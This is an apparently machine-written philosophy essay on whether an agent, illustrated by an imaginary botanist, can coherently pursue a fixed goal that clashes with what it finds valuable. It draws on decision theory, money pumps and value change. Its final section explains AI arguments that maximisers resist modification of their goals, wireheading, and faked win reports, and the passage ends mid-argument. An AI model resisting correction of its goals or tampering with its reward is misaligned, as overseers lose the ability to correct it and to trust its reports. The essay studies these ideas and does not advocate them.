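# Can an agent coherently pursue one fixed goal after learning that the goal does not match what it experiences as valuable?

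## The problem, an example, and four meanings of coherence

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, which in most of this literature means a person. An agent with a single goal can pursue it for years and then find that other things feel worthwhile instead. Whether it can coherently continue is a question for ethics, metaethics (the study of what value is and whether anyone can be mistaken about it), and decision theory (the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences should fit together when it chooses).

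Marit is an imaginary botanist whose one stated aim is to record as many plant species as possible. Two employers have each offered her a post. She would record 12 species a year in the survey post and 3 in the teaching post. She has done both kinds of work and knows that surveying mildly bores her, while teaching absorbs her. She rates the experience of surveying 2 out of 10 and that of teaching 9.

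### Goals, feelings and utilities

Marit's *objective*, or goal, is the one thing she has explicitly said she seeks for its own sake, which is the species count. Philosophers call such a goal final, and they call a goal instrumental when the agent wants it only as a means. Marit wants a sturdy car and a research permit because they help her reach more plants. If the plants grew outside her door, she would lose interest in the car.

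In *Preference Change*, the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli similarly distinguish derived preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from fundamental preferences, which do not. In their example, someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets learns that the left-hand one is the winning ticket, and at once prefers it. No fundamental preference has changed, because this person wanted a winning ticket all along. Marit's preference for the survey post is also derived, from her wish to record species and her belief that the post would yield 12 a year.

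*Felt value* is how good or bad something seems in the agent's own experience of it, as in pleasure, interest, boredom or revulsion. Pleasure "presents as good and attractive", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), but philosophers disagree about what it is. John Locke took it to be a simple feeling that people know only by having it. Gilbert Ryle denied that it was an episode of feeling. He thought that enjoying an activity meant doing it wholeheartedly and without distraction, which is close to what Marit means when she calls teaching absorbing. Bennett Helm holds that pleasures and pains are felt evaluations that depend on a person's larger pattern of concerns, emotions and motives. His account has trouble explaining kittens and infants, who seem to feel pain without such a pattern. Marit's two ratings make sense on all three accounts, but what she can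 conclude from them may differ.

A *utility function* is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers options with a higher expected number. The numbers express the agent's own ranking. In the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, "value" means value according to the agent in question. To find the *expected utility* of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that Marit's utility is simply the number of species she records in a year, and that the survey post has an even chance of losing its funding, in which case she records none. Its expected utility is then

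0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6.

The teaching post gives her 3 species for certain, so she should still gamble on the survey. She would have reason to switch only if the chance of funding fell below one in four. This calculation assumes that a twelfth species is worth as much to her as the first. The goal of "as many as possible" ranks the outcomes but doesn't determine how much risk she should take for a better one.

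That calculation does not use her ratings of 2 and 9. A utility function can give weight to how things feel, but Marit's does not, because the count is her only objective. The word "utility" can be confusing here because Jeremy Bentham used it for pleasure and pain, whereas economists now use it for the weight that an outcome has in a person's decisions. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call these experienced utility and decision utility. They illustrate the difference using the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock, but by the next morning he has forgotten it and is indifferent between the two. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utilities are far apart.

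Marit's case is harder to dismiss as a malfunction because she forgets nothing. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people can measure experienced utility, partly because reports of pleasure and pain follow orderly patterns that are similar across people. They do not infer that people should maximise it. That conclusion would require a separate judgement that experience is a relevant standard for the outcomes in question, and part of Marit's problem is whether she should make that judgement.

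### What Marit may have discovered

The species count may have been a proxy for what Marit wanted all along, perhaps to understand plants or to get other people to notice them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera with a friend because an evening there involved too few steps for their Fitbits. Nguyen does not object to a step count if the person checks every few months whether it has improved their health and drops it if it has not. Value capture happens when a simplified measure from outside, adopted without adjustment, comes to dominate a person's reasoning. Marit's count might have come from a funder that ranks botanists by species recorded.

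If she kept the count under review, dropping it is routine. If it captured her, she may have followed it for years while neglecting whatever it stood for. Nguyen also allows for capture so thorough that people come to describe their values differently. If that had happened to Marit, the count would now be her objective, and she could no longer dismiss it as a stand-in.

Marit's boredom with surveying may instead be evidence that the count matters less than she thought. On this reading, she did seek the count for its own sake, because she believed a long record of species was worth having for itself. Her belief about the count's worth changes, but its worth does not. This reading requires that her goal rested on a belief that could be false, and that her boredom bears on that belief. It may not, since boredom in the field could show only that she dislikes rain.

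Or Marit's values may have changed, in which case she need not have been wrong about anything before. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Blandine, who for years prized the emotional side of life and wanted to play in a band, but has now given that up for particle physics. As Pettigrew tells it, Blandine now cares about something else; she has not found out that music is worse than she supposed. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is choosing between the police and a conservation job. She expects that police work would make her value conformity more, because people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. Marit's interests may have drifted for no particular reason, or her time in the classroom may have led her to value teaching.

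*Value learning* covers the stand-in and evidence readings. In these, Marit learns more about what she values or what is valuable, while the thing she is learning about stays the same. *Value change* means coming to value different things for their own sake.

Marit may end up taking the teaching post on any of these readings, so an onlooker might see no difference between them. Many economists treat talk of preferences as shorthand for choices, and they cannot tell from a single choice which reading is right. Strohmaier and Messerli regard preferences as mental states that cause choices, so for them there is a further fact about what happened in Marit's mind. That fact bears on what she should do next. If the count was a stand-in, she needs to work out what it stood for, and she may find that surveying serves that better than teaching does. If her boredom is evidence, she needs to ask how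 good the evidence is, and one dull season is weak grounds for giving up a life's aim. If her values have changed, more evidence about the count will not settle what she should do. She then faces Pettigrew's question of whether to decide by the values she has now, those she used to have, those she will have when her choice takes effect, or some weighted mixture.

The difference also matters to decision theorists. In Leonard Savage's version of the theory, the utilities of final outcomes are separate from the probabilities of reaching them. New information changes the probabilities, and so can change which act is best, but it does not change the utilities. This is enough to explain the lottery tickets, and it would be enough to explain Marit's case if she had learned that the survey area had few plants. But she still expects 12 species from one post and 3 from the other. To represent her discovery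 as learning, a theorist must assume that her utility function covers something besides the species count, and that her feelings give her information about it. To represent it as value change, the theorist must replace one utility function with another, which the ordinary rule for updating beliefs does not do.

### Four meanings of coherence

Coherence concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, whatever the merits of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes it from responsiveness to reasons. Someone who intends to bet his life savings on a horse race is probably ignoring strong reasons against it, the entry points out, but his beliefs and intentions may still be perfectly coherent. A person could likewise pursue a worthless goal coherently. Philosophers and decision theorists use "coherence" in at least four senses that bear on Marit's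 case.

*Consistency of preference* means that an agent's preferences at one time obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Marit would violate it if she preferred surveying to teaching, teaching to herbarium work, and herbarium work to surveying.

*Consistency over time* means that later choices carry out earlier plans and do not undo them at a loss. Marit would lack it if she bought survey equipment in March and sold it at half price in May to take a teaching post she could have had in March. Some philosophers doubt that such a reversal is incoherent in itself, because they think only attitudes held at the same time can clash.

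*Agreement of will with judgement* means that the agent intends to do what it judges it ought to do. John Broome calls this requirement enkrasia in *Reasons and rationality*, and breaching it is usually called akrasia. Marit would be akratic if she concluded that she ought to teach but did not intend to. The requirement connects intentions to judgements, so it does not apply to a rating of 2 out of 10 until Marit draws a conclusion from the rating about what she ought to do.

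An agent has *mutual support of ends* when its goals, principles and judgements about cases fit together and help to justify one another. The idea draws on the distinction between attitudes that support one another and attitudes that merely don't conflict, which Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, say most recent writers miss. If someone intends to go for a run, believes that this requires getting out of bed, and intends to get out of bed, their attitudes support one another. If they instead intend not to get out of bed, their attitudes clash. If someone intends to go for a run, believes that making dinner requires buying pasta, and intends to call their mother, their attitudes neither support one another nor clash.

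A goal that conflicts with nothing else in Marit's mind could still be as isolated as that phone call. Her count would have support if it fitted her principle that people should know what grows around them and her judgement that listing the plants of a doomed meadow was a good use of a week. If she made that judgement in good conditions and holds it with some confidence, it is a *considered judgement*. Philosophers adjust principles and considered judgements to each other until the two agree, a state they call *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

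Felt value has no settled place among these attitudes. Fogal and Risberg hold that feelings such as pain and hunger cannot cohere or clash with anything, because nobody can have reasons for or against them, but they count being upset by something one takes to be good as a clash. So Marit's flatness cannot make her incoherent by itself if it resembles hunger, but it might if it resembles being upset and makes surveying seem to her not worth doing. Philosophers have paid little attention to incoherence that involves emotions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality.

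Marit could have perfectly ordered preferences and still act against her own judgement. She could also act on her judgement while pursuing a goal that none of her other beliefs support. Whether she can coherently keep her goal may therefore depend on which meaning of coherence we use.

### Two pictures of value

Much of the disagreement about cases like Marit's comes from two views of what makes anything valuable. On one view, the agent's own attitudes determine what is valuable. In the simplest version, all of an agent's reasons depend on its desires or ends, so Marit has reason to record species because she wants to record them. Stephen Darwall attacked a popular argument for this view with an example. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that a cleaver is the most violent means. Jo would be irrational not to intend to use the cleaver, but Darwall denied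 that this gives Jo any reason to use it. Without that intention, Jo's attitudes would be incoherent, which is a different fault from failing to respond to reasons.

On a more refined version, what is valuable for an agent depends on the attitudes she would have after removing any incoherence among them. Critics object that there is usually more than one way to remove it. If Marit's feelings and her goal do clash, she could end the clash by giving up the count or by ceasing to mind the boredom, and a defender of the view must explain which of the two resulting sets of attitudes determines what is valuable for her.

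On the rival view, a person's attitudes can be wrong about what is valuable. Marit could rank every outcome consistently, enjoy every hour of surveying, and still be giving her life to something that doesn't merit it. The evidence reading is easiest to state on this view, because whether surveying merits her life is a fact independent of her attitudes, and her boredom can be evidence about it. The refined attitude view can accommodate this reading too, since Marit may be mistaken about what she would want once her attitudes were in order. The simple version leaves much less room for it. If what Marit wants for its own sake determines what is valuable for her, she can't discover that this want was mistaken, though she can discover that she had misidentified it.

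## What utility theory demands of an agent with one goal

Of the four meanings of coherence, consistency of preference has the most exact definition. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied it in 1944, as a list of conditions, or axioms, on how an agent ranks lotteries. A lottery here is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, such as a survey post with an even chance of losing its funding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four axioms in its entry on decision theory:

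- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery between A and C.
- *Independence*: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, then it finds a lottery between B and any third option C at least as good as a lottery between A and C with the same probabilities.

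If Marit cares only about how many species she records and ranks lotteries by the expected number, she satisfies all four axioms. Her ranking is complete because any two expected counts are either equal or one is larger, and it is transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive. For continuity, take 3, 8 and 12 species. A lottery with a 5/9 chance of 12 and a 4/9 chance of 3 has an expected count of exactly 8, so she is indifferent between it and a certain 8. Independence holds because mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, scales both expected counts by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the larger one stays larger.

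Marit's preferences would be just as consistent if she came to find surveying unbearable. She would also be indifferent between recording 12 species while miserable and recording 12 while delighted. No axiom rules out this indifference, though it sounds odd.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the proof in the proof-checking language Lean 4, so a computer has verified that the function exists and that it is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

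One can build the function by offering Marit lotteries. If 3 species has a utility of 0 and 12 species has a utility of 1, the utility of 8 species is the lowest chance of 12, with 3 as the alternative, that she would accept in place of 8 for certain. She might answer 5/9, but the axioms also allow her to be more cautious and require 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If u represents her preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive number a and any number b, so her utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, which people can measure equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It makes sense to say that one difference in utility is twice another, but not that one outcome has four times the utility of another.

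The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known counterexample to independence in the 1950s. One of 100 tickets will be drawn. In the first choice, many people take $2,400 for certain over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, they take $2,500 on 33 tickets over $2,400 on 34. The two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Independence therefore requires the same preference both times. Some theorists explain the pattern by regret, since winning nothing hurts more after turning down a certain $2,400. John Broome treats the regret as part of the outcome, which removes the conflict with independence. So an agent may care about feelings without breaking the axioms, provided the description of each outcome includes them. As long as Marit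 goes by expected counts, she avoids Allais's pattern, however much regret she feels.

### Letting feeling in without a fixed trade-off

Now suppose that Marit does give her feelings some say. She has three posts to choose from.

| Post | Species per year | Felt value |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 2 |
| Y | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 8 | 9 |

When two posts differ by more than 3 species, she chooses by the number of species. When they differ by 3 or fewer, she thinks the difference too small to matter and chooses by feeling. This seems a sensible way to treat a goal one takes seriously but not fanatically, but it makes her preferences violate transitivity. X and Y differ by 2 species, so she follows her feeling and prefers Y. Y and Z also differ by 2, so she prefers Z. But X and Z differ by 4, so she prefers X, which has more species.

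Some philosophers would defend her. Larry Temkin argues that different features can matter in different comparisons. Someone might compare one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and a third on beauty, and he sees no reason why the three verdicts should form a consistent ranking. Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, preferences that form a cycle cannot all be right.

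The *money pump* is an argument for transitivity that does not depend on the meaning of "better". Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a professor who prefers a first contract to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A dean lets the professor swap contracts for $20 a time until the professor is back with the original contract and $60 poorer. Gustafsson notes that the loss need not be in money. It can be in anything the agent cares about, so long as the agent would give up at least a little of it to get a preferred option. Marit's loss can be in felt value. Let X− be post X with an hour of paperwork every evening, which lowers its felt value from 2 to 1. A recruitment agency that has already placed her in X could proceed as follows:

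1. The agency offers her Y in exchange for X. The counts differ by 2, so she goes by feeling and accepts.
2. It offers her Z in exchange for Y, and she accepts for the same reason.
3. It offers her X− in exchange for Z. The counts differ by 4, so she goes by species and accepts.

She now has 12 species and a felt value of 1. She could have kept 12 species and a felt value of 2 by refusing every offer, and her own rule prefers that outcome. If she also cares about money, the agency can charge her a fee for each swap and repeat the cycle.

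This version doesn't work if Marit knows all the offers in advance, because she can see that accepting Z will lead her to X−. She prefers Y to X−, so she stops at Y and loses nothing. Gustafsson therefore puts the bad trade first. The agency offers X− in exchange for X, and will make no more offers if she accepts. If she refuses, it offers Z on the same terms, and if she refuses that too, it offers Y. Marit reasons backwards. If she reached the offer of Y, she would take it, because she prefers Y to X. So when the agency offers Z, she is really choosing between Z and Y, and she would take Z. Her choice at the start is therefore between X− and Z. She prefers X− because it gives her 4 more species, so she accepts a worse version of the post she already had, even though she knew which offers were coming.

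Marit's preferences stay the same throughout, so this differs from the losses an agent can suffer when its values change between choices.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, doubts that being exploitable, as Marit is, proves an agent irrational. He points out that a resolute agent, who makes a plan and sticks to it, cannot be exploited, though he doesn't think rationality requires anyone to be resolute. Gustafsson answers that accepting X− may well be the right choice for someone with Marit's preferences, and that this is what is wrong with having them. Marit would have a problem even without the agency, because whichever of the three posts she takes, she prefers another.

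She can remove the circle from her preferences by fixing how many species one point of felt value is worth. If a point is worth one species, the totals are 14 for X, 15 for Y and 17 for Z, and she prefers Z. If it is worth a quarter of a species, the totals are 12.5, 11.25 and 10.25, and she prefers X. She prefers X at any rate below four-sevenths of a species per point, and Z at any rate above it. No fixed rate produces a circle, because each post has a single total. But at any rate above zero, she will in some cases give up species for a better experience. She then seeks felt value for its own sake too, so the species count is no longer her only goal.

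She might try to rank options by the count and use feeling only to break ties. This removes the circle but violates continuity. X− ranks below X, because it has the same count but feels worse, and above the teaching post, which has a count of only 3 species. Continuity requires some lottery between teaching and X that she finds exactly as good as X−, but no such lottery exists. Any chance of teaching, however small, brings the expected count below 12 and makes the lottery worse than X−. With no chance of teaching, she gets X, which is better than X−. This may not trouble her much, because continuity has the weakest money-pump defence of the four axioms. Gustafsson offers full money pumps for the other three but only something close to one for continuity.

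Or she could decline to compare some posts. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains only the judgements a person has actually made. Marit may have no view on whether 9 more species a year are worth 7 fewer points of felt value. But if the species count is her only objective, she can compare any two posts by their counts, and she must rank the post with 12 species a year above the one with 3.

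### Two readings of utility

Marit satisfies the axioms whether she ignores her feelings or gives them a fixed weight. Whether utility theory can also describe her as pursuing a goal that does not match what she values depends on what the numbers in a utility function represent.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that people's choices were the only secure basis for claims about utility. In the same spirit, the *constructivist* reading takes the agent's preferences as fundamental and treats utilities as a summary of them. If Marit prefers the survey post, then it has the higher utility for her, and that utility represents nothing beyond her preference. Her boredom matters to her utility only if it affects her preferences, in which case her utility function already includes it. If she said that she cared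 only about species but then chose to teach, a constructivist would conclude that she had misdescribed her preferences, not that they conflicted with her values.

On the *realist* reading, utilities measure something the agent has, such as how much she values each outcome, and her preferences follow from these values together with her beliefs. Her preferences can then fail to match her values. For example, Marit could keep basing her preferences among posts on their species counts even though her actual values would put teaching first.

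Pettigrew adopts realism, mainly because he thinks it matches how people deliberate. They consider what the world is like and what they value, and form their preferences on that basis. New evidence changes their beliefs first and then, often, their preferences. A new experience may likewise change what they value before it changes what they prefer. Under constructivism, preferences change first, and beliefs and values are then inferred from them. Pettigrew wants a theory that people could use when making a decision, and someone who is still deciding can't consult preferences she hasn't formed. An economist who only wants to predict Marit's choices has less reason to adopt realism. But it does fit her case, since she found teaching absorbing before she began to wonder which post to prefer.

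Lara Buchak, in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, separates two questions that are often confused under the word "realism". The first is whether preferences define utility or merely help us discover it. The second is whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real. Functionalists hold that utility is real but that its role in producing preferences is at least part of what makes it utility. On their view, there would be little reason to count Marit's boredom as utility if it never affected what she preferred.

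Buchak also distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. It can mean "given the utility function you have, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. Marit satisfies it by following the count, because the count supplies such a function. If realism is true and her actual values favour teaching, she fails the first instruction without breaking any of the axioms.

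Realism does not show that Marit is in this position. Utility might measure strength of desire, and people can strongly desire things that bore them. Kahneman and colleagues' distinction between experienced and decision utility allows for this. Marit would need grounds for thinking that her ratings of 2 and 9 reveal what she values to show that the gap is actual and not just possible.

### Whether the axioms are too weak

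The contented surveyor, the miserable surveyor and the teacher all meet this standard, so one might object that it is too weak to guide Marit. The traditional reply is that nobody should expect it to, because reason does not judge ends. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, held that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He thought reason could fault a passion only when it rested on a false belief about whether something exists or how to bring it about. Allais took much the same view, writing that ends are "completely arbitrary" apart from the condition of consistency.

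On this view, Marit's boredom reveals no error that reasoning could correct. She has no false belief about how many species each post would yield. Hume could call her pursuit of the count unreasonable if she wanted it only as a means to understanding plants and it turned out to be a poor one, but she wants it for its own sake, so this criticism does not apply.

The reply answers anyone who expected four axioms to supply a purpose in life, but it is a weaker defence of the view that consistency is all there is to practical rationality. Even on Hume's view, people can go wrong in choosing means to their ends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry raises the possibility that someone's preferences could be consistent without favouring the means to their ends. Marit may be an example. If she no longer seeks for its own sake what she says she does, her preferences are consistent but serve the wrong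 end. We can't identify that fault without knowing her ends, which the axioms don't specify.

Another difficulty is that any pattern of choice may satisfy the axioms unless there are limits on what an agent may care about. Marit could defend her circular preferences by saying that X with Z on offer is a different outcome from X with Y on offer. If she can split outcomes as finely as she likes, she can make any choices consistent. Broome allows a preference between two outcomes only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Both remedies involve a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which Hume's followers had hoped to avoid. This modest judgement may stop Marit from inventing distinctions to defend her circular preferences, but it doesn't settle whether a long list of species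 is worth having.

### Goals that hold only for the decision at hand

So far Marit has brought one set of preferences to every choice, but there is good evidence that people don't do this. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which Fischer and colleagues gave students two job offers, one paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and the other $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. Later the students saw the first job again, beside a job with 5 days' holiday and no stated salary, and were asked what salary would make the two equally attractive. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday. Psychologists have found such reversals in many settings, including real bets, and Kim concludes that people often construct their preferences for the problem in front of them.

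A more radical view gives up the single utility function. On this view, a value is a learned influence on decisions that is stronger in settings like those where the agent acquired it. The count might influence Marit's decisions in a meadow, and her pupils' curiosity might influence them in a classroom, with no fixed rate of exchange between the two. It would then be a mistake to ask which of them she really maximises. An agent like this would also have no reason to turn itself into a maximiser of one thing, since that would destroy most of what it now cares about.

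The description may well be true of people, but it doesn't show that they can do without consistency. A theorist can often restore a single utility function by including the setting in the outcome, so that recording a species in a meadow and recording one on a school trip count as different outcomes. This brings back the worry about splitting outcomes too finely. People also seem able to become more consistent when they lose something by being inconsistent. Kim reports that preference reversals clearly disappear in one situation, when experimenters put people through a money pump. Marit also has to choose between the posts as a whole, because she can't take the survey job when she is in the meadow and the teaching job when she is in the classroom.

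Kim's account lies between the radical view and the traditional one. He rejects the demand that all of a person's preferences fit together across every possible decision, because no human being could grasp all the possibilities. He thinks people do have fairly stable values, such as health, wealth and leisure. In his sense, a goal is adopted for a particular decision and determines which of these values count and how much each matters. He gives the example of an undertrained runner who resolves to finish a marathon unless it would do lasting damage. The values of success and health do not by themselves determine whether finishing with permanent damage is better than dropping out in good health, but the goal does. A person is rational in a minimal sense if her preferences are coherent and fit the goal she has adopted.

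By this minimal standard, Marit is rational to take the survey post if her goal for the decision is the highest count. Kim recognises that this standard is too lenient. He imagines Steve, who wants only to make money and is therefore indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, even though one comes with a guaranteed flogging. Steve's preferences fit his goal, but he chose the goal badly. If he had aimed to make money while avoiding pain, he would have done at least as well in his own judgment, however the bets turned out. Kim calls this a second-order failure because Steve went wrong in choosing his goal, not in choosing between the bets.

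Marit would be in Steve's position if enjoyment were among her stable values and she were indifferent between two survey posts that each yielded 12 species, one dull and one delightful. Her real choice is harder, because the post she enjoys yields 9 fewer species a year. Kim raises a similar case, in which one bet offers untold wealth and the other lasting euphoria, and leaves open which goal Steve should then adopt. On his account, Marit should deliberate about her goal as well as her job, but he does not say how to weigh enjoyment against species.

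Marit would also need a standard for that deliberation, and Kim allows that the standard may be the goal itself. Someone committed to being a good son can ask which goal a good son would adopt, and answer that it is the goal of being a good son. Kim calls such goals self-justifying and uses them to stop an endless regress of higher-order decisions. If Marit asks which goal would lead her to record the most species, the answer will very probably be the goal of recording as many species as possible.

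## Why a maximiser judges a change of goal by the goal it already has

Judged by Marit's current goal, keeping that goal is the best choice, and writers on artificial intelligence have made a general argument from cases like this. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost any advanced goal-seeking system would protect its utility function from modification. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this aim "goal-content integrity". The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that always does whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Arbital's online reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* says that such an agent would not rewrite itself to want something else, because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. The argument does not depend on the agent being a machine, so it applies to Marit if the species count is her only objective.

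### The argument for Marit

Suppose a chemist offers Marit a drug that would permanently change what she seeks for its own sake, from recording species to teaching. The argument that she will refuse it has four premises:

1. She ranks all her options, including the option of taking the drug, by how many species she expects to record.
2. She foresees that the drug would change what she does. She would take the teaching post, whereas without the drug she would take the survey post.
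3. She would record 3 species a year as a teacher and 12 as a surveyor.
4. Taking the drug would not bring her extra species in some other way.

Over ten years she expects 30 species with the drug and 120 without it, so she refuses.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Marit knows that after taking the drug she would be glad she had, but when she chooses, she doesn't yet have the goal that would make her glad. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. It would then work against everything it had wanted, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. This applies even if the new goal isn't directly opposed to the old one. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) points out that a robot that wants only to play chess would also resist acquiring an interest in checkers, because it would then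 play less chess.

Marit's reason to refuse is purely instrumental. She only needs to see that she will record more species if she still wants to record them next year. She doesn't need to be fond of her goal or afraid of change. As Bostrom notes, the argument covers only final goals, since she would give up a means such as her car if it stopped helping her record species.

The same reasoning applies to experiences that might change her goal by accident. Suppose she could spend one year as an exchange teacher in a region so rich in plants that she would record 20 species in her spare time. There is an even chance that the year would leave her wanting to teach for the other nine. Her expected total is

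20 + 0.5 × (9 × 12) + 0.5 × (9 × 3) = 87.5,

which is less than the 120 she expects from ten years of surveying. She should turn down the exchange, even though it offers the best single year of botany she could have. A maximiser in her position has reason to stay away from the very experiences that might show her something better.

But if she had already taken the drug, she could use the same argument to refuse an antidote, since going back to surveying would mean less teaching. The argument supports keeping whichever goal one has, so it is no evidence that a long list of species is a better goal than teaching.

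### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases in which it fails. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an act and the utility function it will have at the next step, and its environment responds with an observation. A utility function gives every possible history of acts and observations a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

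Let u₁ be the utility function the agent starts with, u₂ the one it chooses for the next step, and so on. Let h₁ be the history up to the end of the first step, h₂ the history up to the end of the second, and so on. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which give an option the following scores:

- *Hedonistic*: E_fixed[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
- *Ignorant*: E_fixed[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]
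- *Realistic*: E_actual[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

E stands for expected value. The agent calculates E_fixed as if the policy it is assessing, a rule for choosing acts, will also choose all the agent's later acts. It calculates E_actual by taking into account how any rewriting would affect its later acts.

To apply this to Marit, suppose that nobody can record more than 20 species in a year and that her utility for a year is her count divided by 20. A year of surveying is then worth 0.6 and a year of teaching 0.15. Let γ be 0.9, so a constant utility that continues forever is worth ten times its yearly amount. The drug takes effect at the end of the first year.

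If Marit is realistic, refusing the drug is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6. If she takes it, she surveys for one year and teaches from then on, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.95, so she refuses.

If she is ignorant, she assumes that she will go on surveying whether or not she takes the drug. Both options score 6, so she is indifferent and might take the drug because she likes the taste. Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications that leave its present act the same. They worry that such an agent could damage itself by accident.

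If she is hedonistic, she scores each year by the utility function she will have by then. Suppose the drug would make her utility equal to her felt value divided by 10. A life of teaching would then be worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, which beats the 6 she gets from surveying with her present goal. This seems to describe someone coming round to what she finds worthwhile, but she would do better still with a utility function that gives every history a 1, because she would then score 10, the highest possible, whatever she did with her life.

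Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting this constant function is optimal for every hedonistic agent, whatever has happened so far. They give the example of a chess program that finds a fault in its text interface, which lets it set its own utility to 1 permanently by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic program would do so, and would then have no reason to play well. A realistic program would not use the fault, because it would predict winning fewer games if it did.

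The name "hedonistic" can mislead, because the formula contains neither pleasure nor boredom. It rewards an agent for having goals that are easy to satisfy, but Marit can't make surveying absorbing by deciding to want less. If felt value were her fixed objective and she were realistic, she would refuse the constant function, since a life in the car park would bore her. She might still be tempted by a drug that made everything feel like a 10, but it would change her feelings without changing her goal.

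Comparing the scores of 6, 9 and 10 is also a problem because they come from different utility functions, whose zero points and units are arbitrary. Everitt and colleagues supply a common scale by confining every function to the range from 0 to 1. A hedonistic agent needs some convention like this before it can choose between goals, and its preferences don't determine which one. A realistic agent avoids the problem because it scores everything by one function.

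### What the proof assumes

For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that every modification the agent actually makes is harmless by the standard of u₁. Suppose the agent's current policy is the best one according to u₁, and the agent could replace it with one that would respond worse to some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the replacement has a lower expected score, and an agent that chooses optimally will not adopt it. Its next policy is therefore also the best according to u₁, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, provided it would act equally well.

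As Everitt and colleagues say, it is nearly tautological that an agent which scores everything by u₁ does well by u₁. They also show that no optimal policy of a realistic agent includes a harmful change, even if the agent breaks ties at random. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy makes no changes.

The result assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, that it knows what each modification would do to it, and that nobody else alters its utility function. It also assumes that the modification itself makes no difference to the agent's utility or to how the environment responds. This excludes agents that care about what goals they have, and environments in which others treat an agent differently because of its goals. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

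People often don't meet these conditions. Marit may have no idea how a year in the classroom would change her values, and she can't approve or veto each change as it happens. The theorem describes what she would do if she could predict the changes and choose which to allow.

Even a realistic agent may cheat in another way. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board software so that it reports wins that never happened. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot that keeps its number of wins in an internal register. The robot can increase that number without playing, which helps if its goal is to make the register as large as possible but gains it nothing if its goal is to win games. Marit likewise has no reason to invent species, because she wants to record real ones and not just to have a long list.

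### Changes that serve the old goal

A maximiser will sometimes change its goal deliberately. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a rational agent should do so if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its current utility function. They think this will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can see at least part of its utility function.

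Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes serve its current goal only by changing that goal. If some new behaviour would produce more paperclips, the agent could apparently adopt the behaviour and keep its goal. But in their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless its utility function changes, and the scanner would detect a pretended change.

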